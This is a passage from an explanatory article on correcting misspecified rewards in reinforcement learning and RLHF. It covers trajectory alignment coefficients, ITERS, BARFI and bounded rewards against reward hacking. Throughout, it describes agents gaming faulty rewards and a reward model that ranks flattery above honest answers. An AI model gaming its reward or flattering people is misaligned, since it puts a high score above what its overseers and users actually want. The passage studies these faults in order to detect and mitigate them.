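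A car's reward function gave 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, so a policy that crashed on one trip in ten ranked above staying parked. Most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the person compares behaviour from the same starting states.

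When the 11 practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' Hungry Thirsty study saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 93% when they also saw the coefficients. The abstract's figure of a 41% improvement is relative. With the coefficients, their reported mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. But the expert's ranking came from the game's measure of success, so the study shows that practitioners can use a good ranking, but not whether a real expert would supply one.

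*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* set a harder test in 2026, in which participants tuned eight weights in the spacecraft's landing reward. They worked from comparisons that one of the researchers had made between pairs of videos. Five participants saw the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of test runs for the first group and 63% for the second.

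The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test) but fragile. The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. The coefficient saved little work, as participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

The 2026 paper therefore also trains a reward model to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. The usual method, from Christiano and colleagues, penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the further off it is, so a few mislabelled comparisons can have a large influence. In the new method, Soft-TAC, the penalty levels off. Agents trained this way averaged 270.7 seconds per lap in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, compared with 277.7 for the usual method. In the landing task, Soft-TAC agents succeeded 70% of the time, compared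 with 50% for the usual method, but the difference was not significant. But Soft-TAC can't distinguish a mistaken comparison from a correct one that its features can't explain, so neither has much influence on the reward model.

The coefficient can't detect faults in behaviour that nobody ranked. Suppose a person in the corridor example, where each step right earned 1, compares only docking directly with bumping into the wall on A. The coefficient is a perfect 1, even though moving back and forth for ever earns more than docking. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied runs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, 12 such runs gave much the same coefficients as 1,200. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so misjudging a fatal crash lowers it no more than misjudging a slightly slow journey.

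### Correcting the reward during training

Some faults in a reward are easier to recognise than to predict. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes ITERS, a system that lets a user correct a reward as its effects appear. The agent trains for a while, then the system shows the user the agent's ten highest-scoring runs. An agent that exploits its reward will score well, so these runs are a sensible place to look for faults.

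The user marks a short stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong by pointing to a feature or an action, or by writing a simple rule. ITERS keeps the part the explanation identifies and randomises the rest to make 10,000 similar examples. A neural network trained on these examples then predicts how many times the user has marked behaviour like the agent's last few steps. During the next round of training, the agent loses reward equal to that number multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

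Gajcin and colleagues tried this on three faulty rewards:

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Stretches marked, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a grid | Steps cost 1 but turning is free, so the agent turns on the spot | 3 |
| Managing stock | Deliveries are free, so the agent orders too often | 4.3 |
| Motorway driving | Changing lanes is free, so the car does it too often | 123 |

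With a suitable $\lambda$, the agents learned to behave much like agents trained on the correct reward. The motorway needed far more marks because a car can weave between lanes in many ways.

A program gave all this feedback and never missed a fault. A person might overlook one or be unable to see it, like the evaluators who watched the robot hand from a misleading angle. Choosing $\lambda$ is also a problem. On the grid, 0.1 worked best. Smaller values were too weak to correct the agent within 50 rounds, and 0.2 slowed it down, perhaps by penalising good actions too. Gajcin and colleagues could identify the best value because they knew the correct reward, but a real user of ITERS wouldn't know it.

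A program can instead learn how much weight an added reward deserves. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use two nested loops to do this. The inner loop trains an agent on

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,r_{\text{added}}(s,a)$$

The outer loop evaluates the resulting policy by the task reward alone and adjusts the $\phi$ terms to improve it. If the added reward makes the agent do worse at the task, the program can reduce its weight to zero or make it negative. In one grid world, the designer gave 50 points for entering the middle square and 100 for reaching the goal, which encouraged the agent to circle around the middle, and the program learned to penalise entering that square.

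Gupta and colleagues also tested the method, called BARFI, on balancing a pole, where the best possible score was 500, and on Mountain Car, where it was about 1:

| Task and added reward | Added directly | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pole, for copying a good policy | 499 | 487 |
| Pole, for copying a bad policy | 9 | 476 |
| Mountain Car, for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mountain Car, for speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

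Learning the weights reduced performance only slightly when the added reward was good and kept the agent from failing when it was bad. Gupta and colleagues also report that potential-based shaping scored only 9 on the pole task with the good advice and 500 with the bad. This wasn't a fair test of the theorem, because their potentials depended on actions and they don't describe adding the potentials back before the agent chose an action, as Wiewiora's rule for such potentials requires.

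The outer loop selects weights using only the task reward, so it would preserve any fault in that reward. If a car's task reward favoured crashing over staying parked, the outer loop would select whatever weights helped the car collect that reward. The method also learns little about which added rewards help if no policy ever earns any task reward.

Knox recommends a much easier precaution, recording the return from the unshaped task reward separately throughout training. If the shaped return rises while the task return falls, the added reward has begun to replace the goal.

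### Limiting how much a reply can earn

Chatbot developers often have no separate task reward to record, because the reward model is their best estimate of what people want. They can still reduce the incentive to exploit it. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare the score $r$ of each new reply with the score $r_{\text{ref}}$ of a reply from the model before reinforcement learning. They then set the reward to

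$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

The language model's reward is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new reply is better than the reference, computed from their reward model scores. A reply that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993. Raising the lead from 5 to 10 adds less than 0.01. Training therefore strongly rewards the first improvements but adds almost nothing for pushing scores to the extremes, where reward models tend to be least reliable.

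Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with several versions of the reward. Another language model then compared each trained model's replies with those from before reinforcement learning, in a test that corrects for length. After one pass through the training data, the model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of these comparisons, and the one trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%. Rescaling scores by their running minimum and maximum gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping them to within one standard deviation of a running average gave 0%, perhaps because the limits moved up as the scores rose.

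On a second dataset, the bounded reward prevented a collapse in three of four base models. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers judged 200 replies by hand and preferred the trained model's reply about 70% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. They checked only the bounded version, so their results support the judge's reliability more than the size of the improvement.

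Fu and colleagues found that the bounded reward did little to improve the best version of the model that appeared during training. It mainly helped by keeping the model good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

The formula also never changes which of two replies to the same prompt scores higher. If the reward model scores flattery above an honest answer about a business plan, flattery will also get the higher bounded reward. A developer would need better human judgements or a separate test for flattery to discover the mistake.
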